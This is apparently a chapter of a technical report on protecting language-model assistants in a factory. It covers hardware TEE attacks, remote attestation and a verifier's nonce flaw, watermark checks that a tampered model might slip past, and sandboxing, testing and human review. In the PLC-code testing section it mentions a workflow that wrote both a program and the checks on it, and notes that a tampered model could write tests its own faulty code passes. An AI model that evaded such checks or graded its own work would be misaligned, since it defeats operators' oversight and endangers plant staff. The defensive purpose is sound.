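In 2025, two groups demonstrated attacks on TEEs that use physical access to the hardware. Both targeted servers, where Intel and AMD offer TEEs that can hold entire virtual machines.

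Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built a module called Battering RAM, costing less than 50 euros. According to KU Leuven, they used it to extract sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers. The attack requires access to the server's motherboard and leaves no trace. The researchers say software updates can't easily fix the weakness because it lies in how the chips encrypt memory.

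Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. A second attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5, but the attacker needs both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, the equivalent of administrator rights.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that hobbyists could assemble for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The extracted keys included the one that an Intel server, with all its security updates installed, uses to certify its own state. With that key, a server could pass as protected while running everything without protection.

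AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its TEE was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of current processors.

Neither group tested an embedded board, and their results don't transfer directly to one. A Jetson or an Orange Pi uses TrustZone, not the Intel and AMD technologies that the groups broke, and its memory works differently. TEE.fail therefore doesn't prove that a Jetson's TEE has been broken.

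The attacks still matter to a plant. Some plants put server-class machines on the factory floor, and the findings apply directly to those. The attacks are also now cheap enough for someone with modest means, although they still take skill. A TrustZone board without memory encryption is less protected than these servers, because an attacker has no encryption to defeat.

Cloud customers check that a protected server is in a secure data centre. A plant can't do this for a PC beside a machine, so it has to lock the PC in a cabinet and keep track of who has the key.

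### Boards that could hold a model in 2026

The best evidence is for the RK3588, a processor from the Chinese company Rockchip. Both Shanghai prototypes ran models of up to 8 billion weights on boards that use it, and the Radxa board in Mitsubishi Electric's trial has the same processor. But the boards alone don't provide this protection. The researchers modified the secure world's software and the Linux kernel, and a plant would need a supplier willing to do the same and maintain the modified software for years.

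NVIDIA provides OP-TEE on the Jetson Orin Nano, Orin NX, AGX Orin and AGX Thor. The limit is the amount of memory that the bootloader reserves for it. A reply to somnus2021, in *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, puts the default on Thor at 80 MB. The invented plant's base model would need

2,000 MB ÷ 80 MB = 25

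times as much. A configuration file sets the size, so a developer may be able to raise it, but the graphics processor would still be in the normal world.

NVIDIA sells graphics processors with their own TEE, and Thor's graphics processor belongs to the same generation. But according to a reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, the feature seems to work only on separate graphics cards. Thor's processor design supports a newer form of isolation, Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, but in *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU*, a developer reports finding no way to switch it on. Both sources are forum posts, and a software release could change what works on Thor, so a buyer should get a written answer from NVIDIA.

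Boards from NXP, Texas Instruments, Renesas and Qualcomm, and industrial PCs with Intel or AMD processors, have different hardware, and a buyer has to assess each one separately. The same questions work for all of them:

- How much secure memory can the board provide, and does it have to be one unbroken region?
- Can the accelerator read that memory while Linux can't?
- Does the hardware encrypt the memory chips' contents?
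- Who signs the trusted applications, and how quickly do they supply updates?

If a maker answers only the first question, its TEE may be able to hold the model but run it on the processor cores. At the speeds measured in Shanghai, a large model could then take minutes to answer.

None of these designs is worth buying yet for the invented plant. Its expected loss of €800 a year came entirely from stolen PCs, which the TEE designs don't cover. The plant can store the adapter's decryption key and the login keys in the TEE already on its boards, and run the model in the normal world. A supplier whose model is worth millions, and whose customers all have administrator rights, has a much stronger reason to pay for a full design.

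## Proving remotely what a device is running

In the hypothetical plant, each PC checks its own files before it loads the model. Someone with administrator rights could replace the checking program with one that always reports success, and the office server couldn't detect the change. With attestation, the PC sends a signed report of the software it started to a second computer, which judges the report. The signing key stays in a TPM or a protected part of the processor, where ordinary software can't copy it.

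### The roles and the exchange

The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define these main roles:

| Role | Task | In the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report, or "evidence" | Each of the 40 PCs |
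| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A small computer in a locked room on site |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to allow | The office server that hands out adapters, manuals and credentials |
| Endorser | Vouches for the signing hardware | The TPM's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that count as good | The engineer who approves releases |

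One computer may take several roles, but the plant should keep the verifier off the office server, because that server's administrator can already change the adapter on every PC.

With a TPM, the exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the PC a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The PC's TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the registers that recorded the start-up. The signed statement is a quote.
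3. The PC returns the quote and a log of everything it measured.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then recomputes the registers from the log to confirm that nobody edited it.
5. The verifier compares the log entries with its reference values and issues a result.
6. The office server uses the result to decide what the PC may have.

In simplified form, a quote over four registers is

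quote = Sign_AK(nonce ‖ SHA-256(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ R₃ ‖ R₄))

where AK is the attestation key, a private key that stays inside the TPM. The verifier needs the log because the hash alone would show that something had changed without showing what.

The result can reach the office server in two ways. In the RFC's "background-check" model, the PC sends its evidence to the server, which forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport" model, the PC gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to the server until it expires. The passport model suits the plant better because a PC can keep working with a valid result while the verifier restarts.

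### A verifier that ignored the nonce

The nonce stops an altered PC from replaying a quote that it recorded before it was altered. Sokolov (2026) found in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* that a widely known open-source verifier did not enforce this protection.

Sokolov sent quotes from an emulated TPM to Veraison, which implements the RFC's verifier role. Veraison accepted a good quote and rejected two others, one where a measured item had changed and one where he had flipped a single byte. But it accepted an old quote in a new session. Veraison had issued a new nonce for that session and printed it in the result, but neither of its two TPM modules compared it with the nonce inside the quote. Its modules for three other kinds of hardware did make the comparison.

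One added line of code and a short rule fixed the problem in Sokolov's tests, after which the same quote passed in its own session but failed in a later one. The emulated TPM doesn't weaken the finding, because the mistake was in the verifier. Sokolov reported the mistake in June 2026, and in July a maintainer approved a change that makes the quote's nonce available for comparison but does not include the comparison rule. A plant that uses Veraison should therefore check that a comparison rule is active, then resubmit a quote from an earlier session and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

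A correct nonce proves only that the TPM signed recently. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have measured the values long before the TPM signed them. A PC that last restarted in March can send a fresh quote in August that describes its state in March.

### What TPM and TEE reports can cover

A TPM records whatever other software sends it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) extends the record past start-up by hashing files as programs open them and adding the hashes to a TPM register. *Attestation Security*, in the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, describes how a verifier can check both the start-up log and the IMA log against one quote.

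A TEE report comes from the processor itself. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it ties the verifier's nonce to a hash of the TEE's initial code and configuration. The report normally covers the software inside the TEE but not the rest of the PC.

| Question | TPM quote with start-up log | TPM quote with IMA log | TEE report |
|---|---|---|---|
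| Which operating system started? | Yes | Yes, if it includes the start-up log | Only the software inside the TEE |
| Which model file did the runtime load? | Only if the loader records the manifest's hash | Yes, if the IMA rules cover the file | Only if the code inside hashes the file and adds it |
| Which adapter? | As for the model file | As for the model file | As for the model file |
| Has someone altered the running process? | No | No | Not directly, but the TEE keeps administrators out of its memory |

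An engineer has to check that the IMA rules cover the model's weights. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested Keylime on cloud servers with rules that covered every program that ran and every file that the administrator account read. If a plant ran its language model from an ordinary account, as it should, those rules would not record the weights. The plant would need an extra rule for the model's folder.

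IMA also records a file as it was when a program opened it, so the file may have changed since. IMA is part of the Linux kernel. *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for measuring software on Arm devices, notes that IMA and its many extensions all depend on a correct kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can undermine them. Windows PCs have no IMA log.

### Attesting which language model is running

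Several designs from 2025 and 2026 extend a TEE report to cover the model. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server program runs inside a protected virtual machine, hashes the weights it has loaded and puts the hash in the report. The verifier can trust the hash because it has already checked the program that computed it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and an adapter together at start-up, so a different adapter would change the hash.

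*KNOX* (2026) goes further by letting a verifier conclude that a particular answer came from particular weights. It hashes the weights once per run, and each question and answer as it occurs. For a maintenance assistant, this would let an investigator establish after an accident which adapter had produced the advice.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), which is separate from the similarly named 2026 project, offers a way to trace a quantized file back to the developer's original. The method quantizes the model inside a TEE and records the hashes of both versions.

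*KNOX* and the 2026 *Attestable Audit* rely on graphics processors with their own TEE, which the small boards in factory assistants lack. These designs could run on a server in the plant but probably not on a Jetson beside a machine.

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for ordinary Arm devices. The method adjusts the model's weights slightly so that each layer's activations contain a hidden code, or watermark, when the layer is given secret test inputs. While the model runs outside the TEE, the TEE regularly copies a few randomly chosen layers, runs the secret inputs through them and looks for the code. If the code is missing, the device stops the model.

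In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, every watermarked model passed and every unmarked one failed. Checking every 100 tokens made generation 8% to 9% slower on average and barely changed the quality of the answers.

Because each round samples only some layers, an altered model can escape for a while. If a model has M layers, an attacker alters t of them and each round checks k, the chance that r rounds all miss the change is

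P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a 36-layer model with four layers checked per round:

| Layers altered | One 200-token answer (2 rounds) | Five such answers (10 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 79% | 31% |

One PC in the invented plant produces about five answers a day. An attacker who changed one layer would therefore have roughly a one-in-three chance of escaping notice on the first day, and a less than 1% chance of still being unnoticed after five working days.

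*AttestLLM* is designed for device makers who want to stop resellers from installing unapproved models, which limits its use in a plant. It assumes a trustworthy operating system, so it does not cover an intruder who controls the kernel. It has no remote verifier, so the result stays on the device. It also monitors the model's memory and blocks added adapters, including the plant's own. Merging an adapter into the weights would not solve this, because when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a watermarked model, all the layers failed the check. They did not test steering, which the check might miss because steering leaves the weights intact.

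### Attestation without the internet

A plant with no internet connection needs the verifier, the reference values and the TPM makers' certificates on site. Staff can bring these in on approved media. The verifier's software needs updates by the same route.

A remote pumping station may be out of contact for days. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that saves its start-up measurements until it can reach the verifier and get a nonce. The station could meanwhile use a passport that lasts a week, but an intruder who altered the device on the first day could use that passport for the rest of the week.

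*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the component that evaluates the evidence inside or next to the TEE. The device then sends out only a signed result, which saves bandwidth and keeps details of its software private. The framework explicitly covers gateways and edge controllers in industrial plants. It is still a draft, which MITRE, the American research organisation that led the work, released for public comment in July (MITRE, 2026). It also requires a TEE, and many industrial PCs have only a TPM.

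Updates cause more routine trouble than connections. An update to the bootloader, kernel or runtime changes that component's hash, and the verifier treats any unknown hash as a failure. In experiments by Ruffin and colleagues, described in *PRA-TLS* (2026), unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail Keylime's checks. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, a 2025 talk by Sturmann and Peters, lists updates among the gaps that still hold the technology back.

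The plant can avoid this by adding the new reference values before it installs the update. The verifier then accepts both versions during the roll-out. Once all 40 PCs have the update, the engineer deletes the old values so that an intruder cannot reinstall the old version and still pass the check. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends creating the reference values on an isolated computer.

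Manuals may change every week, so their hashes are better left out of the reference values. The verifier can instead check that the plant's signing key signed the manifest named in the log. For adapters, the plant should list the exact version, so that a report with an outdated adapter fails.

The process for updating adapters is still a research topic. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) presents a design that runs private adapters inside a server TEE, but leaves updates to future work. It suggests releasing the key for a new adapter only after the updated system has passed attestation, and studying what happens while old and new versions run side by side.

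Older equipment often has no TPM. Adding one may not be enough, because some trustworthy code must measure the first program that starts. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024) mentions a Keylime prototype on a Raspberry Pi whose developers had to work around the lack of such code. Researchers have tried to attest devices in software alone since at least 2004, as the references in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) show, but a plant has little reason to rely on this when it can buy a PC with a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, which is behind the TPM standard, acknowledges in its draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) that some components will never be able to attest. The plant should list those devices as unattested and give them fewer credentials, instead of treating a missing attestation as a pass.

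### 960 checks a day

If the verifier checks each of the 40 PCs every hour, it makes 40 × 24 = 960 checks a day. Suppose that 0.1% of checks on healthy PCs fail, because of a lost connection or a badly timed restart, for example. The plant would then get

960 × 0.001 = 0.96

false failures a day, or about 350 a year. If real tampering happened once a year, staff would investigate 350 harmless failures for each real one.

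A simple remedy is to repeat a failed check with a new nonce five minutes later and raise an alarm only if it fails again. If the failures are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 960 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00096 a day, or one in almost three years. An altered PC would fail both times, so the repeat check would delay its alarm by five minutes.

An unapproved update on all 40 PCs would make every check fail, causing 960 failures a day. The verifier should group failures that involve the same unknown hash into one alert. It should still count them as failures, because an intruder on the office server could also change all 40 PCs at once.

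The verifier makes 350,400 hourly checks a year across the plant, but each PC restarts only about twice a year, so the start-up measurements change at most about 80 times. Hourly checks are useful mainly for detecting new entries in the IMA log and unplanned restarts. On PCs without IMA, a check at each start and once a day is probably enough.

### What a failed check should trigger

The same draft from the Trusted Computing Group places attestation between identification and authorisation. A device shows its identity, then its state, and only then receives permissions, so withholding credentials is the natural response to a failure.

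| Response | Effect of a false alarm | What an altered PC can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | Someone investigates | Everything, until someone responds |
| Withhold credentials and the adapter's key | The assistant loses access to other systems | Show wrong advice on its own screen |
| Cut the PC off from the network | Nobody can reach it remotely | Show wrong advice on its own screen |
| Shut the PC down | Staff lose the assistant and anything else on the PC | Nothing, if the shutdown works |

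Spina and colleagues suggest issuing and renewing credentials only for machines that pass the check. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends the same for higher-assurance systems, with short-lived credentials where possible. If each credential lasts eight hours and a PC renews it after every hourly check, the verifier can be down for seven hours before any PC loses access. A PC that fails its check would keep its last credential until it expires, so the server should also cancel credentials after a confirmed failure.

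A device's access can be cancelled quickly. In a 2019 test of Keylime, researchers ran an unapproved script on a server. Keylime detected it in under a second, and about three seconds after the violation, the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to the machine.

The plant's server could also release the adapter's decryption key only to PCs that pass attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that does this with the key to a machine-learning model. If PCs needed the server's permission at each start, a stolen PC could not decrypt the adapter after a restart, though an adapter already in memory would stay there until then.

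If a failed check shuts a device down automatically, attackers can try to stop the device by causing a false failure. Keylime's documentation treats a false failure as a successful attack, because other systems that act on the result could fail in turn. *AttestLLM* resets the device when a check fails, which would be a bad choice for an operator panel that staff also use to watch a machine.

For the invented plant, the best response to a confirmed failure is to withhold credentials, send an alert and show a warning on the PC's screen. Technicians then return to the written manuals while someone investigates. An altered PC might suppress its own warning, so the alert should also reach the shift supervisor by another route. A coding assistant that can send programs to a PLC needs a stricter rule. Whatever accepts the program should be the relying party, and it should reject programs from any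 PC without a current passing result.

### How attestation has failed

**The attestation report covers too little.** Spina and colleagues warn that most current practice checks a system only once, usually at start-up, and would miss malicious code that arrives later. File logs help, but Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection by Keylime and IMA. According to the *PRA-TLS* paper, automatically generated policies reduce these problems. Neither the start-up check nor the file logs are likely to reveal steering of the model in memory, so the nightly test questions are still necessary.

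Anyone who extracts a device's attestation key can sign a valid report for a device in any state. TEE.fail shows how to extract such a key from an Intel server. The verifier can't detect the forgery from the report because the signature is genuine. If a plant suspects that someone has opened a PC, it should remove that PC's key from the verifier's list, even if the PC has passed every check.

With Keylime's default settings, an altered PC could register with the TPM of a healthy one. A TPM's built-in endorsement key is unique, and the manufacturer's certificate proves that the TPM is genuine, but the certificate doesn't identify the PC that contains it. Keylime doesn't check by default which machine a newly registered TPM belongs to, and the program on the PC supplies its own name.

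The plant can prevent this by recording each PC's endorsement key before it goes to the factory floor. The verifier must also confirm that the attestation key belongs to the same TPM, which *Peacock* (2026), a paper on a firmware monitoring system, describes as part of remote attestation. Some manufacturers supply a device certificate with the PC's serial number, which saves the manual work. After a main-board replacement, someone has to register the new TPM.

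A related problem arises if the right PC passes the check but the office server then connects to a different one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes a design for protecting cloud traffic to language models, describes the usual solution for TEEs. The TEE includes the key of its network connection in the signed report, so the report applies only to that connection.

An attacker can compromise the verifier. OSV's *CVE-2026-1709* (2026), published in February 2026, describes a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity in Keylime's registrar, the component that records which TPM belongs to which device. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1709*, anyone who could reach the registrar over the network could, without presenting a certificate, list or delete the registered devices and read their public TPM data. The flaw began with version 7.12.0, and an isolated plant that updates its verifier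 once a year could have run the flawed software for many months.

Altering the registrar's records would be worse than deleting them, because every later result for the affected device depends on them. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes keeping the registrations in a tamper-resistant log. Investigators could use the log to identify which results they can no longer trust after a break-in, though it would not prevent one. The plant should also restrict access to the verifier's reference values, since anyone who can add a hash can make altered software pass, and anyone who can read the values can learn which PCs run outdated software.

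Approved software can still be harmful. A passed check, like a valid signature, identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* stresses.

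## Limiting the harm a tampered model can do

Any of the protections described so far can fail, so a plant also needs measures that limit the damage whatever went wrong.

A language model only produces text, which causes damage when a person or program acts on it. Plant operators can intervene at that point even if they haven't noticed the tampering.

| Harm | What has to happen after the model writes the text | What limits it |
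|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A technician follows it | Safety functions and written procedures that don't depend on the assistant |
| Unsafe PLC code | A person or program loads it into a controller | Testing, and no direct connection from the model to the controller |
| Disclosed documents | The screen shows them, or software sends them, to the wrong person | File permissions and network rules |
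| Misused credentials | Software logs in on the model's behalf | Access limits enforced outside the model |

A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still give wrong advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial assistants, gives the example of a model that identifies a cooling failure in a reactor and then recommends a step that breaks a procedure or relies on a suspect flow reading. A technician who can see that the diagnosis is right has some reason to trust the step that follows. The framework therefore scores the action separately. One failed safety check disqualifies the action, however good the rest of the answer is, while "stop and verify" can count as a good answer when the evidence is poor. A plant could grade its own acceptance test this way.

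How far documents can leak depends on the software around the model. In the invented plant, an altered model could show a manual passage to someone who shouldn't see it, but it has no way to send anything from any of the PCs. An altered coding agent that has the plant's signal lists and a network connection might send the lists off site. If another program logged in for it, the agent could also misuse the login without ever seeing the password.

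### The joint guidance on AI in OT

The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency published on 3 December 2025 with eight others from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff in it.
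2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and audits.
4. Build in human oversight and failsafes, and include AI in incident plans.

The agencies' strongest statement, in a table of risks, is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They explain that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false answers. The press release on the guidance (NSA, 2025) lists human involvement and failsafes among the key measures but omits this statement, so a manager who read only the press release would miss it.

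The guidance does accept AI that supports an operator's own decisions. In the invented plant, the assistant could reasonably tell a technician where a valve is. But the technician should use the written isolation procedure to decide whether the machine is safe to reach into, because that is a safety decision.

To show where AI is likely to appear, the agencies use the Purdue Model, a common scheme that sorts a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process.

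| Purdue level | What it contains | AI that the guidance gives as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | None, but they supply data for training |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one line, including operator panels | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
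| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents |

According to the guidance, language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the OT network. The guidance doesn't forbid running them at lower levels, but the newer deployments don't fit this pattern. Rockwell's fine-tuned Nemotron model is meant for operator panels at level 2 and for desktop programming tools, according to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics. Kersting and Benndorf's Fraunhofer assistant loads programs into a PLC at level 1. Of the seven systems they compare, including their own, three can deploy code to a controller.

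Part of the guidance relies on keeping the model away from the controllers. It recommends pushing data out of the OT network so that the AI never needs lasting access to it. A tampered model that works on exported data in the office can't reach a controller, but one running beside the engineering software may be only one step away. In that case, the plant has to recreate on that computer the separation that the network would otherwise provide.

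The agencies anticipated some of this. They expect vendors to sell devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control", and they warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They also advise buyers to ask for the right to switch off AI features and for a warning if the vendor learns that its AI can give improper advice.

### Safety functions that do not depend on the model

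A safety function brings a machine to a safe state by itself, for example by cutting the power to a press when someone reaches through a light curtain. Where AI interacts with equipment and no safe fallback exists, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends adding independent hardware, such as emergency stops or valves that a spring closes when power fails. It also recommends installing shutdown controls that work independently of the AI and testing them regularly.

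These measures should be funded first because they work against a backdoor, a steering vector or an ordinary mistake. However, engineers design them for the hazards they foresee, and a technician can defeat one by following advice to bypass it. The measures also stop being independent if a coding assistant can edit the safety controller's program. The plant should block that access and forbid anyone from bypassing a guard or interlock on the assistant's advice.

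CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as their own senses, temperature sensors or voltage readings. For example, a technician who measures the voltage at a motor before touching it can find out that it is still live if the assistant named the wrong breaker.

### Keeping the model away from the controller

Kersting and Benndorf's assistant deploys code only after the engineer confirms it. They have shown this on one demonstration plant, which sorts coloured metal discs, and plan a quantitative evaluation.

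Requiring an engineer's confirmation stops the model from acting alone. It helps less against an intruder who controls the computer, because the software that waits for the engineer's click also holds the connection to the PLC. It is safer for the assistant to save its code as a file, which an engineer reviews and loads from another computer, though this adds a few minutes per program. Many PLCs also have a key switch that blocks program changes, and the plant can store the key outside the cabinet.

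Misra and colleagues add a useful rule that authority may shrink when evidence is poor or conditions are abnormal. Model output calling for a broader action can't expand that authority, since a tampered model might well produce such output.

### Testing generated code

Even untampered models often write faulty PLC code. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that eight models wrote for 301 tasks. Of these programs, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one compiled program in seven was wrong. When the models wrote code directly, without a repair step, the share of correct programs fell from 87% on tasks with solutions of up to 20 lines to 49% on tasks with solutions of more than 80 lines.

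A plant should also check a generated program's outputs after every scan, the cycle in which a PLC reads inputs, runs its program and updates outputs. In one case a generated program set its outputs wrongly for two scans before a reset restored the right values, so a test that looked only at the end would have passed it. Of 157 such faulty programs, checking only the last scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

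Some faults appear only when a test includes the machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant and tested them on 100 tasks under varying conditions, for a total of 473 cases. In the paper's example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece.

| Result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Share of cases |
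|---|---|
| Task completed, easy tasks | 83.96% |
| Task completed, hard tasks | 24.51% |
| Safety rule broken, hard motion-control tasks | 65.12% |
| Passed a basic check of format and signals, then failed the task or broke a safety rule | 37.33% |

The basic check filtered out almost nothing, because programs covering 98% of the cases had passed it. A model small enough for an industrial PC could easily do worse than GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

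Tests should also come from someone other than the model. In one case, Kim and colleagues found that an automated workflow had written both a program and the properties used to check it. Both wrongly required the receiver to confirm a part before the gripper released it, so the program passed the checks but could never finish. A tampered model could also write tests that its own faulty code would pass.

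None of these programs came from a tampered model, so the figures measure only the ordinary errors a reviewer already faces. Someone who planted a fault would probably choose one that ordinary tests don't trigger, so simulation doesn't replace reading the code. Kersting and colleagues want an engineer to review the code before any simulation, and they add a check against the site's safety standards. According to Lagonsin, Rockwell's FactoryTalk Conductor will connect to the company's controller emulator, Logix Echo, and its simulation software, Emulate3D, which should at least make testing tools easy to access.

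### Network separation and limits outside the model

In the invented plant, each PC needs to reach two machines, the office server and the verifier. That makes 80 connections. If all 42 machines could reach each other, there would be

42 × 41 ÷ 2 = 861

A firewall that allows only those 80 prevents an altered PC from attacking the other 39 or reaching the PLCs. Staff need the rules documented, or someone may loosen them during a fault and forget to restore them. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers where OT data has to reach the business network. They also note that engineering files such as network and logic diagrams stay useful to attackers for a long time, so a coding assistant should be restricted more tightly than an assistant that searches manuals.

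An agent that operates other programs also needs limits on what it can do on its own computer. Rockwell's offline demonstration set these limits with OpenShell, which NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with an ordinary user's rights. A separate program checks every outgoing connection and rejects it unless the destination is on an approved list and the program making the connection is allowed to contact it. The Linux kernel restricts which files the agent can open. When the agent queries a model service that needs a key, OpenShell adds the key outside the sandbox, so the agent never holds it.

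Unlike an instruction in the system prompt, these limits work even if the model misbehaves. A plant should still check several defaults carefully.

| Control | Default | Better setting for a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on individual web requests | Log a violation but let the request through | Study the log first, then switch to blocking |
| File restrictions | Carry on without them if the kernel can't apply them | Refuse to start |
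| Requests for new destinations | Block them and ask an operator | Approve very few, since each approval lasts until someone rebuilds the sandbox |

OpenShell can inspect the content of web traffic. For other protocols, it checks only the destination, the port and the program that is connecting. Engineering software mostly communicates with PLCs over non-web protocols, so OpenShell probably couldn't let an agent read a controller's program without also letting it overwrite that program. The plant should therefore leave PLCs off the approved list.

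OpenShell records a program's hash when the program first connects, so it would accept a program that somebody had altered before then. An administrator can change the rules. Access limits cannot ensure that the code an agent is allowed to save is safe.

### Whether people check what they approve

Several of these measures depend on human approval, but people tend to approve plausible text without checking it, which researchers call automation bias.

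Studies in medicine show that wrong AI suggestions can bias even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Another review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed the same bias with a real language model.

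Other studies found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample of 1,592 members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and the survey suggests that many other participants had no reason to check the advice.

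Technicians are experts with a strong reason to check, so the more reassuring results fit them better. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts at a familiar task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Checking a torque value may mean walking to another building for the manual while the production line is stopped. None of these studies tested plant staff.

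Suppose the invented plant's assistant gave one bad answer on each of 250 working days. If technicians followed 9% of them, they would act on about 22 a year. If they followed half, as the experienced radiologists roughly did, they would act on 125. Human approval is worth having at either rate, but it can't be the only safeguard against injury from a bad answer.

The plant can require more than a click to approve the model's output. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled if they formed their own judgment first. A technician could likewise type a suspected cause before the answer appears, and a code reviewer could write down the expected outputs before reading the program. It is unknown whether this works as well under time pressure.

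The plant can also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a program with a known fault to the review queue, then removing it before anyone can load it. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 such programs, the plant can estimate that review alone misses about a fifth of faults like these.

### Responding to suspected tampering in the invented plant

CISA and its partners want incident plans to cover how to bypass or replace an AI system. The plant should therefore write down who may disconnect PC 17, and where the paper manuals are, before the nightly test questions ever raise an alarm on it.

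The shift supervisor first isolates PC 17 by unplugging its network cable, but leaves the power on. An administrator cancels the PC's credentials on the office server and stops the server from sending updates to the other 39 PCs until someone has checked the server. The supervisor also tells the crews immediately, because a later review would be too late for anyone already working on a machine by following PC 17's advice. Those workers have to stop and compare the advice with the written procedure.

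The plant next preserves evidence. Steering may exist only in memory and disappear when the PC loses power, so someone with the right skills copies the memory before the disk and records the running processes and the start command, while a second person witnesses. The copies contain the adapter and perhaps passwords, so they need the same protection as the PC. The plant also secures the logs held on other machines and the list of people who had the cabinet key. If nobody on site can copy memory, the PC can stay on and disconnected until a specialist arrives.

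The plant then checks the signature of a disk image on another computer and restores the whole disk from that image. Replacing only the suspicious file could leave an altered loader or public key in place. If someone has opened the case, switching to a spare PC is safer. If the approved adapter caused the fault, restoring the image would bring the fault back, so the plant has to re-sign an earlier adapter under a new version number. The restored PC returns to service after it passes attestation and the 600 acceptance questions.

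New keys come after the restoration, since an altered PC would expose them at once. The plant replaces:

- the PC's login to the office server and the runtime's API key
- the passwords of everyone who logged in on that PC
- any password that the 40 PCs share, on all of them
- the adapter's encryption key, starting with the next version

The last job is to review the advice the PC gave since the last good check, and choosing that date takes some care. The nightly test catches steering that alters 5% of answers 91% of the time, so two clean nights in a row would miss it with a probability of 0.09 × 0.09, or under 1%. If the steering altered only 1% of answers, the same test would miss it on about four nights in five. Going back a month is more sensible, and for one PC it is cheap:

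- 5 answers a day × 30 days = 150 answers
- 150 × 2 minutes = 5 hours

If the office server was the source, all 40 PCs are suspect, and the same review covers 6,000 answers and takes 200 hours. The reference PC can rerun those questions in about 33 hours, at 20 seconds each, and staff can start with the answers that differ from the originals. In either case, staff review answers about isolating machines first.

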